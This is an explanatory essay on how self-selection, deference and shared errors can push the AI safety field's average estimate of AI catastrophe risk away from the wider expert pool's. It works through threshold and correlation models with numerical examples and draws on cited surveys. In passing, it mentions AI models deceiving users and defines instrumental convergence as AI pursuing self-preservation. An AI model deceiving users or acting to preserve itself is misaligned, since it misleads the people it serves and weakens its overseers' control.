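# How self-selection skews an expert community's average belief: statistical models applied to AI risk

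## Why a field's average belief can differ from that of the people it recruits from

Self-selection bias arises when people decide for themselves whether to join a group, for reasons related to what a researcher wants to measure. Members of a running club are fitter than their neighbours partly because fitter people are more likely to join. The same can happen with beliefs. AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, mostly attracts people who think such a catastrophe is a real possibility. People who put the chance near zero usually choose other work. The average estimate inside the field can therefore be well above the average among the people it recruits from, even if all of them reasoned carefully and nobody changed their mind after joining.

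Here, the *pool* is everyone who might have joined the field, whether or not they did. The *field* is the people who joined and stayed, in this case those working on AI safety.

The best-known figures for AI researchers at large come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 people with publications in top AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered it. Medians in surveys of AI safety workers are several times higher. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a similar split within a single survey, which asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that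 catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57, though there were only about ten safety researchers and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

Part of any such gap may come from differences in the question rather than in the people. "P(doom)" is the common shorthand for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, but some people mean literal extinction by it while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Estimates also depend on the conditions specified. In the May and June 2026 panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

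### The critics' complaint and the reply to it

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should give estimates of AI extinction risk no weight, partly because of self-selection. In their view, forecasters cannot justify such a probability to a sceptic with past cases, as an insurer can with accidents among similar drivers, because human extinction through AI has no set of similar past events. Nor do they have a theory of technological progress and governance comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. They therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, while the median superforecaster (a person with a strong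 record on earlier questions) gave it 0.38%.

Averaging many answers would help if the errors cancelled out. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they do, and list pressures that all push estimates of AI risk upward. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes a technology is that powerful can reasonably worry that it will go wrong. The safety community is insular, they write, and giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment there. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, so people worried about such risks may be more likely to take up forecasting.

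A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared polling OpenAI and DeepMind staff who work on long-term AI questions to polling philosophers of religion about God. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that most philosophers are.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how far any of them moves the average. In a footnote, they also set aside the reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but it doesn't help estimate the size of a selection effect, which requires counting the people who leave in both directions.

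In July 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that self-selection could affect forecasters as well as safety experts. The comment appeared under *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post about the tournament, and responded to a complaint that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts. The commenter granted that perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% enter AI safety, "but this cuts both ways" because forecasters above 1% may already have left to do safety work, which would make the remaining forecasters unusually unconcerned.

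The reply is right that comparing the people who left with those who stayed overstates the gap. Suppose 100 forecasters hold an average estimate of 15%, and ten of them, who average 60%, leave to work on AI safety. The remaining 90 now average 10%, so the ten differ from them by 50 percentage points, but from the original 100 by only 45. In general, comparing with those who stayed inflates the gap by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the pool that left. This hardly matters if 1% left, but it doubles the gap if half did. The importance of the reply therefore depends on how broadly the pool is defined. People who moved into safety work are probably a small part of everyone with the skills to do it, but they could be a large part of the much smaller group who ever thought seriously about the question.

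AI researchers are an awkward baseline for the same reason, and the two sides disagree even about the direction of the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the choice of career to raise AI researchers' estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that it could lower them, presumably because someone who thinks a technology might kill everybody has a reason not to build it. Both effects could exist at once, and a survey of working AI researchers cannot show which is larger because it leaves out the people who avoided the profession.

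### Selection, influence and knowledge

Suppose safety researchers put the risk from AI at 25% on average, and the pool they were recruited from puts it at 5%. The researchers may have already believed 25% before they took the job, which is *selection*. They may have arrived at 5% and then moved because their colleagues, status and daily conversation all pushed them toward a higher estimate, which is *influence*. Or they may have arrived at 5% and moved for good reasons, after studying arguments and evidence that most of the pool has never seen, which is *knowledge*.

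How much weight an outsider should give the field's average depends on which explanation is right. If knowledge explains the gap, the average deserves extra weight. If selection explains it, the field's higher average adds no information to the pool's estimates, because the field is just the upper part of the same set of opinions. Influence is worse for the field's credibility, because the views of people who started out disagreeing no longer count as independent evidence.

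The critics tend to mix these explanations together. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their complaint about AI researchers as one of selection bias, but half of it concerns what happens after people join, when the community keeps repeating the same message. Signalling is a separate explanation because it may change only what people report, not what they believe. In the forum thread, the commenter who spoke of people overestimating the risk also accused safety workers of having money and status at stake, which is a claim about influence. Another participant replied that AI developers have just as much to gain from playing down the risk, so this kind of explanation is too easy to use against either side.

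Kestin and Soares collected data that all three could have affected. In March 2026 Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They polled the audience before and after the talk, and could match the answers of 89 people. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. Selection is the obvious explanation, since people who choose to attend a talk on that book are unlikely to be a random sample. But the poll also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it took place after more than two years of further AI progress since the survey of AI researchers, so these differences could also have affected the answers.

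About an hour later the median had risen to the 60–80% band. Selection cannot explain the rise, because the same 89 people answered both times. It is harder to tell whether the cause was influence or knowledge. The 15 people with little previous exposure to the subject moved up by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. Newcomers hearing good arguments for the first time would probably move this way, but so would newcomers giving way to a persuasive speaker. There was no second audience listening to a sceptic to help separate the two explanations.

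They also found that how much people had read beforehand did not predict their estimates before the talk, which is weak evidence against knowledge as the main cause. If familiarity with the arguments drove high estimates, the better-read attendees should have started higher. But everyone in the audience had chosen to come, and newcomers who attend such an event are probably already worried, so selection may have hidden a connection that exists in the wider population.

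Field's survey suggests the opposite. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better, but the correlation does not show that familiarity produces worry. People who are already worried have a reason to read the literature, so worry could just as easily produce familiarity. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted chose to reply, which adds another round of self-selection. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the same warning about its own participants, that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than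 experts in general.

In a statistical model of self-selection, each person in the pool gets an estimate of the risk, a rule determines who joins the field, and the estimates don't change. Any difference between the field's average and the pool's therefore comes only from that rule. If the difference in real surveys is larger than such a model can produce with plausible numbers, then influence, knowledge or the wording of the questions must explain the rest.

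### Log-odds and the spread of opinion

Percentages are a poor scale for this work because they stop at 0 and 100. A person who goes from 1% to 5% has changed their mind a great deal, and a person who goes from 50% to 54% has barely moved, yet the two steps are equally long. Log-odds fix this. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

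log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The log-odds scale has no floor or ceiling. The step from 5% to 25% is 1.85 on this scale, larger than the 1.10 step from 25% to 50%. A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The models also have to describe how opinions vary across the pool, usually with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The curve is fully defined by its mean, which is its centre, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

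The *reference case* is a hypothetical pool of experts whose estimates follow a normal distribution in log-odds, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.4. One standard deviation below the centre is a log-odds of −5.34, or about 0.5%, and one above is −0.54, or about 37%. Roughly two thirds of the pool therefore give estimates between 0.5% and 37%. The ends of that range differ by a factor of more than 70, though neither is an outlier.

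These illustrative numbers were chosen to resemble the AI researchers' answers, and the match is good. The case implies a mean of about 16%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0.1% and 73%. Kauk reports a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The scatter is 23 percentage points in both. The fit fails at the bottom, because an answer of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, which a normal curve can't include. A more serious weakness is that the example uses AI researchers, who are also self-selected, to represent the pool.

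### Two meanings of "bias"

Critics who call the field's estimates biased may mean that the field's average differs from that of the pool it recruits from, or that the field's average differs from the truth. The two claims need different evidence.

A researcher can, at least in principle, estimate the difference between a field's average belief and that of the pool it recruits from by asking the field and a representative sample of the pool the same question. The *selection gap* is the part of that difference, measured in log-odds, that comes from who joined the field.

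Measuring how far a field's average belief is from the truth is a separate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if election forecasters systematically favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias. A catastrophe that can happen only once allows no such check. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to assess the forecasts. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a person who said 5% will have given that outcome a probability of 0.95 and a person who said 25% will have given it 0.75, so the evidence will favour the lower estimate by a ratio of less than 1.3 to 1.

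A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster gets a different set of events. To be 95% confident of seeing the better forecaster ahead, an observer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. This setup makes the forecasters harder to tell apart than necessary. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, then by a rough calculation about a thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic score. But there aren't a thousand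 events comparable to human extinction either, so their conclusion still holds for extinction risk.

Most models of self-selection therefore measure how far a field's average belief is from the pool's, without measuring how accurate either one is. Suppose the pool's average estimate of the risk is 5% and the field's is 25%, with the whole difference due to who joined. The selection gap is 1.85 in log-odds, whatever the true risk is. If the true risk is 2%, selection favored people with larger errors, but if it is 30%, selection favored people who were closer to the truth.

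## The basic model: people join when their estimate passes a threshold

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the self-selection argument to forecasts of when AI will reach human level. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, so AI researchers as a group will expect human-level AI sooner than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. In the forecasts AI Impacts examined, the median person working on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts treats this difference as a rough upper limit on the bias, because expertise could explain some or all of the difference.

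The verbal argument gives little more than an upper limit. Calculating the size of the skew requires an explicit rule for who joins, and the simplest rule has a single cutoff. Each person in the pool has an estimate x of the risk, measured in log-odds. Across the pool, x follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. People join the field if their x is above t, the *entry threshold*, and stay out otherwise. The model assumes that nobody's estimate changes before or after this choice.

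### From the threshold to the field's average

How selective a threshold is depends on where it sits relative to the pool. A 7% threshold would keep almost nobody out of a pool of pessimists. So the first step is to measure the distance from the pool's mean to the threshold in standard deviations:

α = (t − m) / σ

The rest needs two standard functions. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, equal to e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The people who join are the area to the right of α:

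share who join = 1 − Φ(α)

To find their average position, weight every z above α by φ(z), add up the results and divide by the share who join. The adding up would normally be tedious, but the slope of the normal curve at z happens to be −zφ(z). The sum of zφ(z) from α upward is therefore just the height of the curve at α. (*Endogenous Selection Models*, a set of online notes, uses the same step for the lower tail.) Dividing by the share gives

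λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

Statisticians call λ the *inverse Mills ratio*. It is the joiners' average distance above the pool's mean, in standard deviations. Converting back to log-odds:

field's mean = m + σλ(α)

The selection gap is σλ(α). It is always positive and grows as the threshold rises. If the threshold is at the pool's median, λ is 0.80.

The same method applied to squares shows how much the members of the field disagree with each other. The average of z² among joiners is 1 + αλ, and subtracting the square of their mean gives

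field's variance = σ²[1 − λ(λ − α)]

The product λ(λ − α) is between 0 and 1 for every threshold, according to *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of William Greene's textbook *Econometric Analysis*. The field's members therefore always agree with each other more than the pool's members do. The cutoff produces some of this agreement without any evidence, although outsiders sometimes read agreement among specialists as a sign that the evidence led them to the same conclusion.

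None of these steps requires anyone to reason badly. The rule is sensible, since a problem is more worth working on if it is more likely to be real. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia similarly model the decision to start a business. People in their model enter a market if their estimate of their own skill is high enough. These estimates are noisy but correct on average, yet the people who enter are more confident than those who stay out.

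### The reference case

As an illustration, give the reference case an entry threshold of 7%, which is a log-odds of −2.587. The pool's median of 5% is −2.944, and its standard deviation is 2.4. Then:

α = (−2.587 + 2.944) / 2.4 = 0.149

The area to the right of 0.149 is 0.441, so 44% of the pool joins. The height of the curve there is 0.3945, so λ is 0.3945/0.441, or about 0.895. The selection gap is 2.4 × 0.895 = 2.15, and the field's mean is −2.944 + 2.15 = −0.80, which is a probability of 31%.

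So a pool centred on 5% produces a field centred on 31%, even though the 7% threshold is barely above the pool's median and nearly half the pool joins. The shift is large because opinions in the pool vary widely. People just above 7% join, but so does everyone at 30%, 60% and 90%, while everyone at 0.1% stays out. The 56% who stay out average about 1%, and the average for the whole pool, taken in log-odds, is still 5%.

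With a threshold of 7%, 44% of the pool joins, which roughly matches the survey of AI researchers on which the pool is based. In the survey's journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 47% of those asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave 10% or more. The normal curve puts only 38% at 10% or more. The survey figure is probably higher because people tend to answer in round numbers, and 10% is a popular one.

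The variance formula gives the field a standard deviation of 1.38, against 2.4 in the pool. Selection also weakens relationships inside the field. If each extra year of studying AI slightly raises a person's estimate, that effect looks smaller among people who passed the threshold. *Limited Dependent Variables* shows that the apparent effect shrinks by the same factor as the variance, which leaves only a third of it in the reference case. The less-studied people who got in were unusually worried for other reasons, and this masks the effect. A link between reading and worry weakened this much would have been easy to miss among the 89 people polled at Soares's Harvard talk.

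### Changing the threshold and the spread

| Entry threshold | Pool's standard deviation | Share who join | λ | Selection gap (log-odds) | Field's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 65% | 0.565 | 1.36 | 17% |
| 7% | 2.4 | 44% | 0.895 | 2.15 | 31% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 26% | 1.252 | 3.00 | 52% |
| 7% | 1.2 | 38% | 0.997 | 1.20 | 15% |

Even a threshold of 2%, which excludes only about a third of the pool, makes the field's average estimate more than three times the pool's. With a threshold of 20%, the average person in the field thinks a catastrophe is slightly more likely than not, although the average person in the pool thinks it very unlikely.

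The last row keeps the reference threshold but halves the spread, and the field's average falls from 31% to 15%. The threshold is now more standard deviations out, so λ goes up a little, but each standard deviation is half as large. If experts on some other danger mostly agree about its size, the estimates of people who choose to work on it can't be very different from those of people who don't. Estimates of AI risk differ enormously even between informed people, so selection can skew the field's average much more.

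Nobody knows the real threshold, and it probably differs between a student choosing a first job and a professor who would have to give up a laboratory.

### Why a larger survey does not help

Sampling error comes from polling too few people and shrinks as the sample grows, but the selection gap does not. Suppose we poll 100 randomly chosen members of the reference field. Their answers have a standard deviation of 1.38, so the standard error of the average is 0.138, and a 95% confidence interval around the expected result runs from 26% to 37%. With 10,000 members, it runs from 30.5% to 31.7%. Both intervals are fine as estimates of the field's average but badly wrong as estimates of the pool's average, because polling more members of the field only narrows the interval around the field's average.

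Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, sums this up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump supporter and saying so in the survey. With even a correlation this small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400.

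The effect of growth in the field depends on how it grows. If the pool doubles and the threshold stays the same, the field doubles and the gap doesn't change. If the threshold falls from 7% to 2%, perhaps because salaries improve, the field grows by about half and the gap drops from 2.15 to 1.36. Meng makes the general point that the relevant size of a self-selected group is the fraction of the population it includes, rather than the number of people.

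### When belief is only one reason among many

A hard threshold implies that the members of a small field hold extreme beliefs. Suppose only 2% of the pool works on AI safety. If belief alone decided who joined, they would be the most worried 2%, all with estimates above 88% and with an average of about 95%. Surveys of safety workers find nothing that extreme. Most people who take the risk seriously never work on it, because they like their present job, lack the right skills, can't move city, or applied and were turned down. Some people who think the risk is small do safety work because the problems are interesting or because someone offered them a job.

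One way to allow for this is to give everyone their own threshold, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 7%, with the same standard deviation as the estimates and independent of them. About 46% of the pool now joins, almost the same share as before, but the field's average estimate drops from 31% to 19% because many of the people who join have ordinary estimates and unusually low thresholds.

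The general version combines everything that affects the decision, including belief about the risk, salary, location, friends, skills and luck, into a single score for a person's inclination to join. The score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its correlation with the log-odds estimate is ρ. A person joins if their score is above α, which is now set so that the right share of the pool joins. When ρ is 1, the model reduces to the hard threshold, and when ρ is 0, belief is unrelated to who joins.

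The field's mean follows quickly. When two normal variables have correlation ρ, a person who is one standard deviation up on the first is, on average, ρ standard deviations up on the second. The joiners' average score is λ(α), by the earlier derivation. Their average estimate is therefore

field's mean = m + ρσλ(α)

and the selection gap is ρσλ. *Limited Dependent Variables* gives this result under the name *incidental truncation*, because the cutoff applies to one variable and shifts the average of another. The variance becomes σ²[1 − ρ²λ(λ − α)].

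If 2% of the pool joins, α is 2.05 and λ is 2.42. A correlation of 0.32 then gives a gap of 0.32 × 2.4 × 2.42 = 1.86, which lifts the field's average from 5% to about 25%.

With a correlation of 0.32, belief accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's inclination to join (0.32² = 0.10), and everything else varies about three times as much as belief does. A person who puts the risk at 0.5% has a 0.6% chance of joining, compared with 1.5% for a person at 5% and 3.4% for a person at 37%. Even so, the field is five times as worried as the pool, because the few who join come disproportionately from the most worried people. Someone at 37% could still reasonably say that worry doesn't drive people into the field, since almost everyone as worried as they are does something else.

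The field's average depends on the share who join and on ρ as follows, with the pool's median and spread as in the reference case:

| Share of pool that joins | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.32 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 17% | 30% |
| 2% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 41% | 75% |

Defining the pool more broadly makes the field a smaller part of it but also changes ρ, so the columns do not show that the gap can be made as large as one likes this way. Adding a million people who could never have done the work lowers the correlation, because their beliefs make no difference to whether they join. The new people may also have a different median and spread.

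The hard and soft versions differ most in how much disagreement remains in the field. With a hard threshold at 7%, the field's standard deviation is 1.38 and nobody is below 7%. With a soft threshold, 2% joining and a ρ of 0.32, the standard deviation is 2.29, nearly the same as the pool's, and about a quarter of the field is below 7%. A survey that found many safety researchers with low estimates would therefore be strong evidence against a hard threshold, but it would not rule out selection, and the field's average could still be 25%.

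### The same gap without the bell curve

Meng derives a formula for the gap that assumes no distribution. Let r be the correlation, across the whole pool, between a person's estimate and whether they joined, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let f be the fraction who joined. Then

field's mean − pool's mean = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This identity is exact for any group drawn from any population, whatever the reason people ended up in it. If 2% of the pool joins, the square root is 7, so an r of 0.11 is enough to produce the field average of 25%. (This is the same situation as a ρ of 0.32. The r is smaller because recording only whether people joined loses most of the information about how inclined they were.) If half the pool joins, the square root is 1 and the same r would raise the average by only 0.26 in log-odds, from 5% to about 6.4%.

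For comparison, if 2,000 people were picked at random from a pool of 100,000, chance alone would give an r of around 0.003 in either direction, and the group's average would typically differ from the pool's by about 0.05 in log-odds. Most social scientists would consider an r of 0.11 a weak correlation, but it is about 35 times what random recruitment would produce.

However, nobody can calculate the identity's r from a survey of the field, because everyone in the field joined and there is nobody to compare them with. Meng could calculate r for the election only because the votes were eventually counted.

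We also can't assume that r or ρ is large just because people chose to be in a group. *Limited Dependent Variables* analyzes data on 753 married women, 428 of whom had paid jobs. Economists had good reason to expect that the women who worked were the ones who could earn more, even after allowing for education and experience. The estimated ρ was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.18. There was no sign that the women's choice to work had distorted the wage estimates, but with a standard error that large, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

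### Which assumptions matter

According to *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, a 1992 review by Winship and Mare, models of selection are only as good as their assumptions about how people are selected. Errors in some of the assumptions above do little harm, but errors in others can change the answer a lot.

The choice of curve makes fairly little difference when a large share of the pool joins. With the hard threshold at 7%, switching from a normal curve to a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with many more extreme values, scaled to the same standard deviation, moves the field's average from 31% to 28%. The choice matters more when only 2% join, because the result then depends on the far tail. With a ρ of 0.32, heavier tails in both belief and inclination raise the field's average from 25% to 35%.

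Ding (2014), in *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models*, reanalysed three real data sets that other researchers had studied with selection models and found signs of heavy tails in all of them. Whether there appeared to be a selection effect depended heavily on the distribution he assumed.

The soft-threshold model relies less on the normal curve than its derivation suggests, because people's estimates don't have to be normally distributed. According to *Limited Dependent Variables*, it is enough that the inclination to join is normally distributed and that the average estimate rises linearly with it, though the chapter adds that linearity is itself a rather specific assumption.

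The method can also work surprisingly well. The same chapter uses a 1987 *New York Post* article about households earning at least $100,000, which had an average income of $142,000 and made up 2% of American households. With the single assumption that the logarithm of income is normally distributed, those figures imply an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. But the cutoff and the share above it were both known, and economists had long experience with the shape of the income distribution, whereas for AI safety the cutoff and the share are guesses.

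Letting thresholds vary at random, rather than giving everyone the same one, reduced the field's average from 31% to 19%. But thresholds may be correlated with estimates. Perhaps the people who worry most about AI also understand it best, and so have the most lucrative alternatives to give up. That would raise their thresholds, and with a correlation of 0.5 the average falls further, to 13%. Or perhaps worried people tend to have friends in the field who make it easier to join. That would lower their thresholds, and with a correlation of −0.5 the average rises from 19% to 24%. Both explanations are plausible, and researchers can't distinguish them with a survey that asks people only for their probability of catastrophe.

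The model assumes that beliefs are fixed before entry, and this is the assumption most likely to mislead. The model describes what people thought when they decided to join, but a survey measures what they think now, possibly after ten years of working alongside others who joined for similar reasons. Suppose the field's average is 25%, a gap of 1.85, and fitting the model to it gives ρ = 0.32. If the true correlation at entry was only 0.2, selection would account for 1.16 of the gap and bring the average to 14%. The other 0.68 would have come from influence or knowledge, but the fitted model would wrongly attribute it to selection too. Estimates that people gave before they chose their jobs are needed to separate these explanations.

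## Errors people share and errors of their own

So far each person's estimate has been a single number. To ask how wrong the estimates are, and not only how much they differ, split person i's estimate into a target and two errors, all in log-odds:

xᵢ = T + c + eᵢ

The target T is the estimate a perfect reasoner would give with all the evidence anyone has today. The *shared error* c is the part of each person's error that everyone in the pool has in common. The *idiosyncratic error* eᵢ is the part independent of other people's errors, and it averages zero across the pool.

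The pool's average is then T + c. The field's average is T + c plus the average eᵢ of the people who joined. Subtract one from the other, and both T and c cancel:

selection gap = average eᵢ among those who joined

Selection can only act on differences between people. An error that everyone shares shifts the average beliefs of the pool and the field in the same direction, and affects the gap between them only indirectly, by changing how many people pass a fixed threshold.

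As an illustration, suppose the target is 5%, so that the reference case is right on average, and then add a shared error to everyone's estimate:

| Shared error | Pool's average | Share who join | Selection gap | Field's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9% | 29% | 2.85 | 25% |
| 0 | 5% | 44% | 2.15 | 31% |
| +1 | 12.5% | 61% | 1.53 | 40% |

A shared error of +1 moves both averages further above the target but shrinks the selection gap. The field's average rises by only 0.38 units because the error also brings in many new people with estimates just above 7%, which holds the average down. This small rise depends on the hard threshold. In the softer version, where 2% of the pool joins and the correlation between belief and inclination is 0.32, the same error raises the field's average from 25% to 46%, or about 0.9 units.

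The shared error doesn't show in the spread of answers. A pool with a target of 5% and a shared error of +1 gives the same answers, person by person, as a pool with a target of 12.5% and no shared error, so no survey of opinions, however large, can distinguish them.

Accounting researchers have the same problem with forecasts of company earnings. Barron, Kim and colleagues show in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (1998) that an analyst's expected squared error is the sum of a common part, C, and the expected variance of the forecasts, D. The average of N forecasts has an expected squared error of C + D/N, so averaging shrinks only the idiosyncratic part. With 100 people and the reference spread of 2.4, D/N is 2.4²/100, or about 0.06. If shared errors are typically about 1 unit, they then make up about 95% of the average's expected squared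 error.

Barron and colleagues can calculate C because companies eventually report their earnings, which shows how far off the average forecast was, but nobody can do this for forecasts of human extinction.

Disagreement among forecasters is an easily measured substitute for uncertainty. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) finds that how well it works depends on how stable the forecasting environment is and how far ahead people are looking. On both counts, it seems poorly suited to forecasts to 2100 about a technology that changes from month to month. Some economic surveys also ask each forecaster to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, which measures uncertainty directly instead of inferring it from how closely forecasts cluster (Liberty Street Economics, 2015). But this only captures doubts that people know they have. If everyone relies on the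 same faulty assumption, they may all report narrow ranges around the same wrong answer.

### How errors come to be shared

A reader who misunderstands an accurate report makes an error of their own, but if the report itself is wrong, everyone who reads it carefully makes the same error. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. In groups of four, 600 people estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. They had a thermometer that was always right, though the instructions warned that it could be noisy, and from the second round they also saw each other's previous estimates. In some groups the software altered those estimates separately for each reader, while in others it altered an estimate once, before storing it, so several people could see the same wrong number.

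The groups with stored errors spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value. Their members followed each other about as much as people in the other groups did, but this did more harm because the errors they followed were correlated. The task was artificial and the alterations were small, at most 5 units on a scale from 50 to 250, but the mechanism needs only a common record that people consult.

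People can also share an error before they communicate. In the first round, before anyone had seen another estimate, the participants mostly guessed too low, probably because they had similar ideas about how warm rooms are. People in the pool for AI safety must share some ideas too. Perhaps nearly everyone finds human extinction hard to take seriously because it sounds like science fiction, which would push their estimates of the risk down. Or perhaps everyone has seen the same films, which could push the estimates up.

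Deference spreads one person's error to everyone else. Suppose everyone in the reference pool gives 30% of the weight to a famous researcher's estimate of 28%, and the rest to their own view. The pool's average rises from 5% to 8.8%, while its standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 1.68. With fewer extreme opinions to select from, the field's average drops from 31% to 24%, and the selection gap nearly halves, to 1.19. An outside observer would see more agreement and less selection, which both look like good signs. The field's average is now closer to the target of 5%, but the pool's average, which used to match the target, is now too high.

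Agreement can grow because information is getting worse. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who fall back towards the same long-run average when their information is out of date, so their forecasts converge while each of them has more reason to be uncertain. This could describe researchers who last studied AI risk closely several years ago and have since relied on the general rule that new technologies turn out fine. Their agreement would show little more than that they share this rule.

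Many errors affect only part of the pool. Suppose 10% of the reference pool reads a book that wrongly raises their estimates by 2 units. About 75% of them pass the threshold, compared with 44% of everyone else, so they make up 16% of the field. Their error affects selection like any other difference between people, but averaging the field's answers doesn't remove it, because the readers are all wrong in the same direction.

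### Evidence or noise

A person's estimate can differ from the rest of the pool's because they know something, so a difference isn't always a mistake. A researcher who has spent a year testing whether AI models deceive their users has evidence that most of the pool lacks. Their estimate still has an error relative to the target, since they have seen only part of the evidence, but it may be smaller than most people's.

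Suppose everyone starts from a common view of 5% and moves as far as their own evidence justifies. Measured in log-odds, these shifts have a standard deviation of 2 among people with a lot of evidence and 0.5 among people with little. People join if their estimate is above 10%, which is 0.75 above the common view. About 35% of the well-informed people pass this threshold, but only about 7% of the others do, because weak evidence rarely justifies moving that far. If the two groups are the same size, 84% of the people who join are well informed.

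This is the argument for trusting the field more than the pool. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes a similar pattern in lending, where better signals make applicants' scores follow their true ability instead of bunching around their group's average.

The case for discounting the field uses the same arithmetic. Suppose everyone has the same evidence, but half the pool has erratic judgement, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and the other half has steady judgement, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Again, 35% of the erratic group and 7% of the steady group pass the threshold, so 84% of the people who join have erratic judgement.

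*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves both halves of this for an employer choosing between job applicants. If the employer hires fewer than half of them and picks those with the highest raw assessments, the group with the noisier assessments is over-represented, because more of its members get very high assessments by chance. If the employer first moves each assessment towards the average, and moves the noisier ones further, the group with the more accurate assessments is over-represented instead. Both results reverse when the employer hires more than half of the applicants.

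In AI safety, the equivalent of this correction is for people with strong impressions but weak evidence to move their estimates towards the common view before acting on them. Some surely do this and others don't, so the field probably contains both unusually knowledgeable people and unusually excitable ones. We can't tell the proportions from their estimates, because both kinds of people give the same numbers.

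Even if people's estimates differ only because they have seen different evidence, the field's average should be adjusted downwards. In the example, the well-informed people who join the field have an average estimate of 30%. The 65% of well-informed people who stay out have equally good evidence but average 1.6%, and the average for both groups together is 5%. An outsider who listens only to the field therefore hears from well-informed people, but mostly from those whose evidence pointed to a higher risk. The outsider can consistently trust a safety researcher's knowledge more than that of a random member of the pool and still think that the field's average is too high.

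Financial analysts provide a real example of informed people staying silent. In the model in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News* (Scherbina 2002), each analyst combines information shared by all analysts with a private signal about a company's earnings, and publishes nothing if the result is too far below the common view. If the private signals are worthless, everyone reports the common view and there is no bias. In US data from 1983 to 2000, the average published forecast was more optimistic for companies on which analysts disagreed more, as the model predicts when private signals are weaker than the shared information. *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (Scherbina 2008) found that the share of analysts who stopped updating their forecasts predicted disappointing earnings, which suggests that those analysts had unfavorable information.

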